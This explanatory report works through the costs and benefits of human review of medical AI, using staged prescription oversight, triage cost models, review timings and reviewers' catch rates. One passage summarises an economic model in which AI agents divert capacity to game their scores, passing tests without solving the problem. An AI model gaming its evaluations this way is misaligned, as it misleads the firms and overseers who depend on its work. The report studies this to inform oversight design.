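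Suppose each review takes a physician 3 minutes at $3 a minute, and each patient gets one prescription. Under the company's version, review costs $18 per patient in the first stage, $9 in the second and about $0.90 in the third. Patients pay $4.99 a month. Review costs an average of $10.80 per patient over the first 500 patients and about $1.40 over 10,000. An analyst estimating the cost of the service at scale should use the $1.40 figure, but cannot combine it with the safety record of the first 100 patients, who had the most protection.

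The option being evaluated also includes the conditions for loosening oversight. ABC News reports that the first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, respectively. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These are sensible tests for gross failure but weak measures of harm. If no serious event occurs among 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, and among 500 patients, about 0.6%. The physicians are also judging prescriptions the AI has already written, so automation bias may explain some of the agreement.

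The stages can also last longer than planned. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians are to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that after five months the pilot was still in its first phase, and physicians had agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. That rate would fall short of Nolla's 95% target. A budget that assumes sampling will begin on the earliest possible date will probably be too low.

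The acne pilot has several comparators. Some of its patients would otherwise have seen a dermatologist, some would have waited months, and others would have bought a cream from a shop or done nothing. The AI saves the most money in the first group and probably improves health the most in the last. An evaluation needs to estimate how many patients fall into each group, because comparing the AI only with a dermatologist's visit would overstate the savings and could miss most of the health gain.

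Most of the oversight costs fall on Nolla. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company responsible for monitoring, maintenance and cybersecurity, including separate systems for testing and live use. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude liability for harm that the AI's output causes. State staff also have to read Nolla's monthly reports, a cost that doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

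### What the law requires as a minimum

The Utah agreement relaxes only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the agreement leaves open whether the tool is a medical device that needs federal review. If it is, the cost of that review belongs in the evaluation too.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Suppliers must build each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU estimated the yearly cost of such oversight before it passed the law.

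The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including many medical devices. The Act applies its high-risk rules to systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a screening system that a hospital installs in January 2027 may never come under them. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. An analyst therefore needs to know when the system goes into use, whether the supplier is likely to redesign it and whether the hospital counts as a public authority.

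Article 14 of the EU AI Act rules out an AI that nobody can override, but it lets people review either all of its outputs or only some. Where the Act's oversight duties apply, the legal minimum is the cheapest oversight a European hospital may consider, and any oversight beyond that has to be worth the extra cost.

### Two answers from the same emergency departments

The choice of whose costs to count can change a result more than any detail of the technology. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI that helps nurses decide how urgently each arriving patient needs care. The AI predicts the risk of critical illness, emergency surgery and admission, and recommends a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, but the nurse makes the final decision. The data cover three emergency departments in one US health system, for 180 days before and 180 days after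 each adopted the tool.

After adoption, nurses placed 35.4% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9%, and more patients could use a fast track. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. Visits rose 9.6%, from 81,464 to 89,259, and revenue rose from $138.3 million to $153.7 million.

The researchers measured the revenue but not the costs. They assumed the departments started with a 5.8% operating margin (revenue minus costs, as a share of revenue), which puts the initial costs at $130.3 million. They then estimated the later costs in two ways.

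| | Hospital management model | Public policy model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | $15.4 million | $15.4 million |
| Extra costs | $2.9 million | $14.5 million |
| Gain in operating margin | $12.6 million | $0.9 million |
| Break-even price of the AI per visit, if efficiency rises 5% | $66.02 | $4.69 |

The hospital management model treats 70% of costs as fixed, because an emergency department has to keep staff and rooms ready however many patients arrive. Another 20% is supplies and drugs, which rise with the number of visits. The last 10% is overtime and contract labour, which depends on the total hours of care. The extra visits therefore added about $2.5 million for supplies and drugs and about $0.4 million for overtime and contract labour.

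In the public policy model, costs rise in proportion to revenue, so the margin stays at 5.8% and the gain is 5.8% of $15.4 million. The researchers describe this as a constant cost per visit, but their total does not quite match that description. At a constant $1,600 per visit, costs would have risen by about $12.5 million, for a gain of about $3 million.

The break-even prices are the most a hospital could pay for the AI per visit without losing money. They come from a simulated 5% gain in efficiency, which is also the reduction in length of stay that the researchers attribute to the AI after adjusting for other influences. The $12.6 million instead includes the whole 9.6% rise in visits. Dividing it by the number of visits after adoption gives a price of about $141 per visit, and dividing the $0.9 million gives about $10. For a hospital, $66.02 is better supported than $141 because it does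 not credit the AI with the whole increase in visits.

Neither model includes the price of the AI or the cost of deployment, oversight, monitoring or security. Together, these must stay below the break-even price. They almost certainly would at $66.02 per visit. At $4.69, just over a minute and a half of a specialist's time at $3 a minute would use up the whole margin. The evaluation also assigns no value to patients' health, so its results would not reflect harm to a patient whom the AI wrongly rated as less urgent.

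The researchers argue that hospitals should use the management model, which is reasonable for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool. A public payer has a different interest, because the $15.4 million in extra revenue came from insurers, government programmes and patients. For society, that revenue is a transfer, and the gain depends on what would have happened to the patients who made the 7,795 extra visits. The benefit could be large if they would have gone untreated, but if they would have gone to another hospital nearby, much of the gain is revenue taken from that hospital.

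The researchers also have a financial interest in the higher figure. Danaher, whose subsidiary Radiometer sells the tool, funded the study. Levin and a colleague, Jeremiah Hinson, work for another Danaher subsidiary and can receive royalties from the technology. The researchers have published the model as a spreadsheet, so readers can test other assumptions.

### When saved staff time is money

Levin and colleagues also modelled a department where demand is already met, so faster care brings in no extra patients. A 5% gain in efficiency then supports a price of $8.00 per visit, but only if the hospital cuts its overtime and contract labour by 5%. If it cannot, the time saved produces no cash, and the hospital's accounts show a loss at any price for the AI.

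In a crowded department, saved time also brings in money when staff use it to treat patients who bring in more revenue than they cost. An analyst should count any other benefit of the saved time, such as seeing patients sooner, as a health gain or as the value of other work, but not also as a cash saving.

The distinction can reverse the result for the screening service. Suppose, for illustration, that the hospital sends one image in five to outside readers at $15 each and salaried specialists read the rest. The AI would save $150,000 a year in outside fees but cost $316,400, so the hospital's spending would rise by $166,400. It would also free about 3,330 hours of salaried time, worth $600,000 at $3 a minute. If the specialists spent those hours on equally valuable work, the health system would still gain $433,600. A finance director who counts only the hospital's spending could therefore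 correctly reach the opposite conclusion from a health economist who also counts the value of the specialists' time.

### Counting the oversight of human care

One objection to counting these costs is that it holds AI to a stricter standard than human care. Doctors make mistakes too, yet nobody requires a dermatologist to have two colleagues approve an acne prescription, the check Nolla describes for its first stage. If paying for such checks makes an AI unaffordable, patients who would have used it may get slower care or none.

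The objection is fair when an analyst counts oversight costs for the AI but not for the alternative. Human care also involves supervision, audits and liability insurance, and many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. Analysts should count these costs, and the errors that remain despite them, for both options. If the invented screening service already has a second specialist read one image in ten, it currently costs $825,000 a year, not $750,000, and any AI option that makes the second reading unnecessary should be credited with saving $75,000.

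An AI may need more oversight than the clinicians it is compared with, even when the costs of both are counted the same way. A tired radiologist makes mistakes in one reading room for one afternoon, while a faulty software update can cause the same mistake in every hospital that uses the product. A new AI also has a shorter track record than a profession does. These are reasons to expect more monitoring of the AI, at least at first, but the options should still be compared in order of cost. If a second approving physician adds $9 per prescription and almost no health benefit, the pilot should drop the second approval.

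### Who pays for checking and who benefits

The party that pays for oversight is often not the one it protects. Suppose an audit costs a hospital $60,000 a year and prevents $100,000 in harm. If the hospital would bear only $30,000 of that harm, through compensation and repeat treatment, it loses $30,000 on the audit. Patients and other payers gain $70,000, so society as a whole gains $40,000. Utah's ban on disclaiming liability narrows this gap between private and social benefit, because the company that decides how much to check bears more of the cost of the harm. The gap can be wider for security, where an incident may hurt people who have no dealings with the hospital.

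Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models the problem for a whole economy. Firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it from useful work to a task that only earns them a good score, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Each agent chooses the diverted amount b to maximise

m(X) × Π(A − b) + f(b)

where A is the firm's AI capacity, Π is the profit from the capacity left for useful work, and f(b) is the value of the score to the agent. X is the total diversion by all firms. The more there is, the higher the probability q of a common loss that leaves only a fraction ρ of output. The term m(X) is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, and equals 1 − q + ρq. If q is 2% and ρ is 0.6, for example, it is 0.992.

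No single firm can noticeably change X, so each treats the risk of the common loss as given. But diversion at each firm still adds to that risk, and other firms and their workers bear most of the increase. A firm that pays for verification (checks that reduce its agent's incentive to divert) therefore gets only part of the benefit.

More verification by every firm may still not make people better off. Pinter finds that it raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly offsets the fall in diversion. He also finds that people can gain if all firms together move a little of their budget from AI capacity to verification, because diversion and the common risk then fall while useful production does not. A firm acting alone has no reason to make that shift for the sake of the others.

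The model concerns AI agents that pursue their own scores, so it applies to a hospital's image reader only by analogy. At its central parameter values, diversion is low and the common risk adds little to it. Pinter took those values from frontier AI models' answers, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the difference between private and social value does not depend on them. An analyst can account for that difference by calculating net monetary benefit separately for the hospital and for society. If a layer of oversight is worthwhile for society but not for the hospital, the hospital will probably omit it unless a regulator requires it, a payer funds it or the hospital becomes liable for more of the harm.

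## Measuring the cost of human review

The screening service can spend just under three minutes of a specialist's time on each image, and the hospital has to find out whether that is long enough for a proper check. Existing staff do the reviews during their working day, so the cost doesn't appear on an invoice as the licence fee does, and someone has to time the work and put a price on it.

### From a list of steps to a cost per case

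In micro-costing, an analyst lists every resource that a task uses, measures the amount of each, and multiplies it by its price. Where a task consists mostly of staff time, analysts often use a version called time-driven activity-based costing. It needs two numbers for each step:

Cost of review per case = sum over all steps of (minutes × cost per minute of available capacity)

Available capacity is the time a person can spend on cases, after leave, meetings and training.

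To fill in the formula, the analyst follows a sample of cases from the AI's output to the final decision and records who does each step and how long it takes. This should include steps that no protocol mentions, such as logging in to a second system or phoning a colleague. A step that happens only in some cases counts in proportion to how often it happens. Suppose a nurse takes 3 minutes to check an AI-drafted discharge letter, at $1 a minute, and sends one letter in ten to a doctor, who takes 5 minutes at $3 a minute. Review then costs $3 + (0.1 × 5 × $3), or $4.50 a letter. If the doctor checked every letter instead, at 3 minutes each, review would cost $9 a letter.

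Second opinions and disagreements are easy to overlook because they are rare, but they take a long time. In Norway's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either suspects cancer, two or three of them meet to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, allowed 1 minute for each reading, 5 minutes for each meeting with an average of 2.5 radiologists, and an hour for each recall. Only 7.2% of women need a meeting and 3.2% a recall. Averaged over all the women screened, reading takes 2 minutes of radiologist time, meetings 0.9 and recalls 1.9, so timing only the reading would miss more than half of the work.

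An evaluation of an AI should count the change in each of these steps. Hovda and colleagues estimate that replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 3.3 working years of radiologist time per year nationwide, or about 4.5% of the total workload at the breast centres. If the AI also raised the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra tests would take 4.6 working years, more than the AI would save. On their figures, a recall rate of about 4.9% would cancel the saving.

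Training costs the same per reviewer however many cases each one checks. If ten specialists each spend four hours learning to use an AI reader, the training costs $7,200 at $3 a minute, or about $1,600 a year over five years. Part of this cost recurs when staff leave or the supplier changes the software.

### What a minute costs

The cost per minute is the yearly cost of employing a person, including pension, insurance, room and equipment, divided by the minutes that person is available. Hovda and colleagues used 180 working days a year instead of the standard 226, to allow for professional discussions, education, breaks and sick leave. At seven hours a day, that is 75,600 minutes instead of 94,920. A specialist who costs $226,800 a year costs $3.00 a minute with 180 working days and $2.39 with 226. Checking all 50,000 images in the screening service for 2 minutes each would cost $300,000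 a year at the higher rate or about $239,000 at the lower.

Interruptions should count once, either in the minutes per case or in the available capacity. The Norwegian system recorded the time from opening a mammogram to entering a score, and the longest reading lasted 4 hours and 47 minutes. The researchers dropped readings of more than 10 minutes, assuming that the radiologist had stopped to do something else or forgotten to log out. These were only 0.6% of readings but about 15% of the recorded time, and dropping them cut the mean from 48 to 41 seconds. The researchers then rounded it up to 1 minute to cover work that the system had not recorded. Since the 180 days also allow for breaks, they may have counted some of that time twice. Their finding that AI saves a modest share of radiologists' time still holds, because a generous estimate of reading time makes the saving look larger. But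 the choice matters a great deal for a budget, since with 30 seconds a reading and 226 working days, all the reading in Norway takes 2.6 working years instead of 6.5.

Budgets should use the mean reading time. The median Norwegian mammogram reading took 25 seconds, but multiplying that by the number of readings would give a total about 40% too low, because a few slow readings raise the mean.

Asking staff how long a task takes is less reliable than timing it. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), a pilot of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, most doctors reported saving hours a week. System logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The logs covered only frequent users, who should have saved more time than the full group surveyed.

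Logs can also overstate the time spent on a note, because the note may stay open while the doctor does something else. For this reason, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) put trained observers in the consulting room for *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. Observation is more accurate but expensive, so their study covers only nine clinicians.

### Measured review times in 2025 and 2026

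Most recent studies time a whole task with and without AI, so the time with AI includes checking its output. The results differ by task.

Documentation time usually fell when AI drafted the notes. Tan and colleagues observed 169 consultations at a Singapore hospital, and documentation took 15% less time with the AI, including time spent editing the draft and copying it into the patient's record. The clinicians were experienced users who chose which clinic session to run with the AI. Total time per patient did not change significantly (13.7 minutes without the AI and 13.2 with it), so the hospital could not have booked more patients. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) uses the records of more than 10,000 emergency visits, and *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* covers 68 patients at an orthopaedic office. Both found larger percentage reductions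 than the Singapore study.

A meta-analysis, *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, combines 17 studies that counted editing time and finds that documentation time fell overall. The results varied widely, and their pattern suggests that small studies with unfavourable results may be missing. Few studies time editing separately. *For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology in dentistry and other care, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. In the Singapore clinics, all the documentation took that long with AI.

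Checking AI-drafted replies to patients used up the writing time that the drafts saved. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital as they sent 919 replies, each starting from either an AI draft or a blank page. When clinicians kept at least a tenth of the draft, the median time spent writing was 74 seconds, against 88 from a blank page. But they took 53 seconds to start writing instead of 34, because they had to read the draft as well as the patient's message, so the total time was almost the same.

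Clinicians who started from a draft discarded nearly all of it in 302 of 529 cases, and those replies took a median of 171 seconds. That was not significantly different from the time for replies written from scratch, but the discarded drafts clearly did not save time. The clinicians chose when to use drafts, so the messages they answered with and without them may have differed in difficulty.

Other research on replies has similar findings. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a US study of 10,679 replies in which access to drafts increased reading time and did not change replying time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts and that savings were inconsistent.

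Radiologists usually read medical images faster with AI, though the time saved ranged from trivial to large. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025) compares radiologists in Singapore reading with and without AI, and junior residents saved the most time. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026), three radiologists wrote reports from AI drafts, and one of them became slower. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (2026), AI saved 8 seconds on liver scans when radiologists had to report every abnormality, but 1 second when they had to report only suspected cancer. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of AI for prostate scans, found that few studies measured reporting time. Among those that did, the time fell from 170 to 66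 seconds at one extreme and rose from 4.0 to 4.7 minutes at the other.

| Task | Source | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic notes, Singapore | Tan and colleagues | 5.3 min | 4.5 min |
| Emergency department notes | *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* | 254 s | 173 s |
| Orthopaedic notes | *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* | 81 s | 55 s |
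| Replies to patients (at least a tenth of the draft kept) | Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | 157 s | 153 s (not significant) |
| Mammograms, consultants | *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* | 81 s | 70 s |
| Mammograms, junior residents | The same study | 70 s | 50 s |
| Chest X-ray reports | *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* | 114 s | 105 s (not significant) |
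| Liver scans, all abnormalities | *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* | 38 s | 30 s |

An evaluation needs to count both the time saved and the time still spent on review. A supplier may advertise the 11 seconds that consultants saved on a mammogram, but the hospital still pays for the other 70 seconds.

The largest source of review times is Germany's breast screening programme, where 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use an AI viewer. The software tags some examinations as normal and alerts a radiologist who judges an image normal when the software rates it as highly suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean reading time of 39 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds for the rest. The median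 for those rated highly suspicious was 99 seconds.

This does not show that the AI saved time, because the researchers could time readings only in the AI viewer, and the images that it tags as normal are probably the easier ones. But the figures are useful for estimating the savings from selective review. The AI tagged 59% of the examinations in the AI group as normal, and these took up only about 46% of the reading time. If radiologists stopped reading them, the hospital would save a smaller share of reading time than of readings, and the remaining readings would take longer on average.

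### How much of the output needs checking

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested how well an AI's stated confidence can guide selective review, using document work of the kind that regulated financial firms do, such as extracting fees from fund documents and reconciling account balances. The test was a benchmark, mostly on synthetic documents, and did not take place inside a firm. Four AI models did six tasks in three set-ups:

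- The plain tool only did the task.
- The citing tool also quoted a source and stated its confidence for each item.
- The re-reading tool did the same, then checked and corrected its own work.

Ahuja calculated what share of items a person would have to check, starting with those with the lowest confidence, to leave errors in no more than 1% of all items. For a realistic estimate, he set the confidence cut-off using half of the cases and applied it to the other half, and for a hindsight estimate, he set it after the errors were known.

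| Set-up | Items correct | Share to check, realistic | Share to check, with hindsight | Kept errors within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 37.5% | 20 of 20 tests |
| Citing | 94.8% | 49% | 40% | 17 of 20 |
| Re-reading | 94.8% | 44% | 47% | 16 of 20 |

The plain tool was slightly more accurate than the citing tool but needed about twice as much review, because its output didn't help the reviewer decide which items to check first. A buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the plain tool, even though it costs more to use.

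For the plain tool, the real burden is about 2.7 times the hindsight estimate (100% against 37.5%). For the citing tool, it is only about 1.2 times the estimate. Hospitals can make the same mistake in a pilot if they look back at the AI's errors and count only the images a specialist would have needed to check. That count is too low because the specialist did not know at the time which images those were.

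The re-reading tool's 44% is lower than the share needed with hindsight, which should be the minimum. The cut-off probably let reviewers skip items that needed checking, and this tool did exceed the error limit most often. The citing tool also exceeded the limit in three tests, although Ahuja calls the re-reading tool the only set-up that did.

The 49% is an average for particular documents and may not apply to medical images. Even on these documents, the stated confidence was a weak guide. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63 for the citing tool and, across all set-ups, only 0.52 on summaries of real filings. A hospital can still use the method by setting the cut-off on one group of local patients and testing it on another before budgeting for the saving.

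### When reviewers are scarce

The hospital pays a specialist $3 a minute, but the opportunity cost can be much higher if it has a backlog and cannot hire. Suppose an extra hour spent on urgent scans would produce health benefits worth $500. Checking all 50,000 images for 2 minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, so the review would cost about $833,000 instead of $300,000.

The same hourly price applies to the time the AI frees. Specialists would spend 5 minutes on each image without the AI but spend 2 minutes checking its work, so it frees 2,500 hours a year. That time is worth $450,000 at the specialists' pay and $1.25 million at $500 an hour. A shortage of specialists therefore strengthens the case for an AI that frees more of their time than its review takes, and weakens the case for one that creates work for them, for example by flagging patients for an extra assessment.

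Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, studied a tool of the second kind at Stanford Hospital. Their model estimates a patient's risk of dying within 12 months. A high estimate prompts staff to offer advance care planning, a conversation about the treatment patients would want if they became too ill to decide. Acting on the AI's output is different from checking it, but both take up the same limited staff time.

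The researchers valued each outcome by health spending in the six months after discharge:

| | Planning takes place | No planning | Effect of planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient for whom planning is appropriate | $28,613 | $37,085 | Saves $8,472 |
| Patient for whom it is not | $14,970 | $11,646 | Costs $3,324 |

On these figures, acting on the model's flags breaks even when about 28% are correct, since $3,324 ÷ ($3,324 + $8,472) ≈ 0.28. Nigam Shah, the senior member of the team, rounds this to one in three in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022).

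The team then simulated 5,000 days of admissions, using 178 real patients whom a palliative care nurse had assessed, with the model equally accurate in every scenario. If staff completed every conversation, using the model saved roughly $1,400 per admission compared with no planning. The hospital got just under half of that benefit if staff had time for only one conversation a day, and almost all of it if they had time for five. Delays also reduced the benefit, because many patients went home within three days. It fell to about 75% if a conversation took two days on average to arrange and complete, and to 62.5% if it took four. With a 10% refusal rate, three conversations a day and a two-day average, 66% of the benefit remained.

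Holding the conversation after discharge recovered much of the loss. The hospital would gain more from reaching half of the missed patients this way than from adding one inpatient conversation a day, whatever its starting capacity. Shah believes that without the analysis the hospital might simply have expanded its inpatient service.

The simulation probably understates the effect of limited capacity, because it capped only the conversations with correctly flagged patients, and staff would also spend time on patients flagged in error. It also treats lower spending as the benefit, although the researchers acknowledge that the purpose of planning is to match care to patients' wishes.

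An evaluation should therefore count only as many checks as the staff can do and treat the remaining outputs as delayed or unchecked. In the screening service, a 2-minute check of every image takes 100,000 minutes a year. One specialist with 75,600 available minutes would leave about 12,200 images unchecked.

### The EU's estimate of what oversight costs

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published with the proposal for the AI Act, put the cost of human oversight at €7,764 a year for an organisation that uses a high-risk system. Elsewhere it gives a range of €5,000 to €8,000. The figure comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Standard Cost Model, which estimates the time that each legal duty takes and multiplies it by an hourly wage. The total has three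 parts:

- €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's working year
- €500 for software
- €864 for 27 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, spent on hiring, software upgrades and training.

These amounts do not depend on how many cases the system handles. A tenth of a working year is 126 hours, on the Norwegian assumption of 180 seven-hour days, which is enough for 2-minute checks of about 3,800 cases. Spread over 50,000 images, it allows 9 seconds each, far less than the 25-second median for reading a mammogram in Norway. The screening service's full review would take 13 times as long and would need specialists, who cost much more than €32 an hour.

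The €7,764 estimate is plausible for a system that one person supervises and can stop, which is closer to monitoring than to human review. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know what kind of oversight the law would require. The European Commission describes estimates made with this method as a theoretical maximum, because many companies already do some of the work. But a hospital where a clinician must check every output would spend far more than €7,764, so an analyst should not use that figure as the cost of human review.

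### Review costs in the screening service

The same method gives the cost of both full and selective review. Suppose that selective review covers the 30% of images where the AI's confidence is lowest, which is more cautious than the 20% assumed earlier. These images are harder, so each check takes longer and more often needs a second opinion.

| Illustrative figures | Full review | Selective review |
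|---|---|---|
| Images checked each year | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| Opening the image and earlier scans | 0.25 min | 0.25 min |
| Reading it and comparing it with the AI's report | 1.25 min | 2.25 min |
| Correcting or signing the report | 0.30 min | 0.50 min |
| Second specialist's opinion, averaged over all checks | 0.20 min | 1.00 min |
| Time per checked image | 2 min | 4 min |
| Cost per year at $3 a minute | $300,000 | $180,000 |
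| Saving left from $433,600 | $133,600 | $253,600 |

A second opinion adds 4 minutes to 5% of full-review checks and 5 minutes to 20% of selective checks. The running total excludes the $1,600 a year spent on training.

Each additional 10% of images selected for review costs $60,000 a year, so selective review is cheaper than checking everything only if the selected share is below 50%. At the 49% that Ahuja measured for the citing tool, it would cost about $293,000. If the hospital had chosen its 30% figure with hindsight and the real share were 1.2 times as high, it would cost about $216,000.

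Selective review also leaves 35,000 images a year that no specialist sees. Its $120,000 advantage over full review holds only if specialists would have prevented less than $120,000 of harm by catching errors in those images.

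## Estimating how much harm human review prevents

Human review reduces harm only when the reviewer notices a mistake that would have hurt the patient and corrects it. A reviewer can also cause harm by overruling an AI that was right. The value of reviewing one case is therefore:

Value of review = (p × c × L) − ((1 − p) × w × M) − K

- p is the chance that the AI's output contains a harmful error.
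- c is the catch rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer notices and puts right.
- L is the loss from each error that reaches a patient.
- w is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.
- M is the loss from each wrongly overturned output.
- K is the cost of the review.

Suppose that 0.4% of the AI's outputs in the invented screening service contain a harmful error, that each error costs $5,000 if nobody stops it, and that a two-minute review costs $6. Ignoring wrongly overturned outputs for now, the expected loss without review is 0.004 × $5,000, or $20 per image, and review prevents a share c of it. Review breaks even if it catches 30% of errors. If it catches 60%, it prevents $12 of harm per image, for a net benefit of $6 per image, or $300,000 a year. If a better AI halved the error rate to 0.2%, the break-even catch rate would double to 60%, and the same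 reviewers would provide no net benefit.

### Putting numbers on the terms

To estimate p, the hospital needs a sample of local images with confirmed diagnoses, and it should count only errors that would change a patient's care. Harmful errors are rare, so the sample has to be large. If 1,000 images contain four harmful errors, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 1.0%, and the break-even catch rate from 12% to more than 100%. Forty harmful errors in 10,000 images would narrow the break-even range to 22–42%.

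The loss L is the cost of extra treatment plus the money value of lost health. If an error adds $2,000 in treatment costs and the patient loses 0.03 QALYs, valued at $100,000 per QALY, L is $5,000. If the next screening round would find a missed cancer anyway, L includes only the harm from the delay.

The catch rate is the hardest term to measure. In the screening service, a reviewer who approved every report without opening the image would be right 99.6% of the time, so high agreement with the AI is weak evidence that reviewers catch errors. A better method is to mix images with known AI errors into the reviewers' normal work, count how many errors they correct, and intercept any they miss before the result reaches a patient.

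Noticing an error may not be enough to fix it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined what happens after an AI makes its first error while working through a clinical case in steps. In a group of hospital cases, a structured correction resolved the error by the next checkpoint 74% of the time, compared with 26% for a bare rejection and 24% for no intervention. New potential harm followed 28% of the structured corrections, against 16% of the cases left alone. An evaluation should credit review only with the improvement over no intervention, which is 50 percentage points for structured corrections. A reviewer who spotted 60% of such errors and gave structured corrections would then raise the share resolved by about 30 percentage points.

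### Shallow and deep checks

A reviewer can glance at the AI's report or read the whole image again. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, treat the effort spent on checking, s, as a choice. When a worker hands a task to an AI, the expected cost is:

C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w

Here C_a is the cost of running the AI, C_v(s) the cost of checking, p_a the chance that the AI is right, φ(s) the chance that the check detects an error, and C_w the cost of redoing the task by hand. A redone task succeeds with probability p_w, so the catch rate in the value formula corresponds to φ(s) × p_w. The redoing term is new, but it adds only about 4 cents an image for the screening service (0.4% × 60% × $15). The model has no term for correct outputs that a worker wrongly overturns.

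Huang and colleagues assume that each extra unit of effort detects fewer additional errors and costs more. Early checks find the obvious mistakes, while deeper ones need independent recalculation or a second expert. The results below apply one of their curves, φ = 1 − e^(−αs), to the screening service, where φ is the share of errors caught, s is the review time in minutes, and α is chosen so that two minutes catch 60% of errors.

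| Illustrative check | Errors caught | Harm prevented per image | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 37% | $7.35 | $3 | $4.35 |
| 2 minutes | 60% | $12.00 | $6 | $6.00 |
| 3 minutes | 75% | $14.94 | $9 | $5.94 |
| 4 minutes | 84% | $16.80 | $12 | $4.80 |

The best check for the hospital lasts about 2.4 minutes. The reviewer may choose a different length, because workers in the model weigh their own benefits and losses, which are usually smaller than the institution's. Suppose a specialist values a caught error at half of what it is worth to the hospital, and a minute of effort at $3. The specialist would check for about 55 seconds and catch about a third of the errors. If the specialist valued a caught error at a quarter of what it is worth to the hospital, even the first seconds of checking would not be worth the effort, and the specialist would approve everything.

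Workers in the model therefore either do the task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A small change in ability or incentives can move a worker abruptly from one group to another. A more accurate AI can lower the quality of the work if it leads people who check badly to delegate the task instead of doing it themselves. These effects can occur even when workers are neither careless nor biased. The model's results suggest paying workers to check where the hospital can observe it, because this makes checking more common.

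Huang and colleagues also applied the model to one clinician's chest X-ray readings. The clinician matched the experts on 17 of 38 cases (44.7%) alone and 15 (39.5%) with the AI, while the AI alone matched them on 14 (36.8%). Huang and colleagues infer a detection rate of only 9.3%, even though the clinician spent an estimated 107 seconds per case on checking. This estimate illustrates the method but is weak evidence about clinicians, because it depends on the one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with the AI.

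### How often clinicians catch an AI's errors

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, lowers the catch rate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, and very experienced ones 45.5%. When it was correct, both groups rated about 80% correctly. The experiment may overstate the problem because it built trust first. It may also understate the problem because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and reviewers have less reason to stay alert when errors are rarer.

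A trial in lung pathology had a more realistic error rate. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. The pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of the 120, so they caught at most 27, or 23%. Automation bias explains few of the misses. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and in only 12 did the pathologist's answer change from right to wrong. Some cases are hard for both people and AI, and review cannot catch errors that the reviewer would also have made. Multiplying the AI's error rate by the reviewer's, as if the two were independent, therefore overstates the catch rate. The same AI did well as a diagnostic aid, correcting 477 readings that pathologists had got wrong alone.

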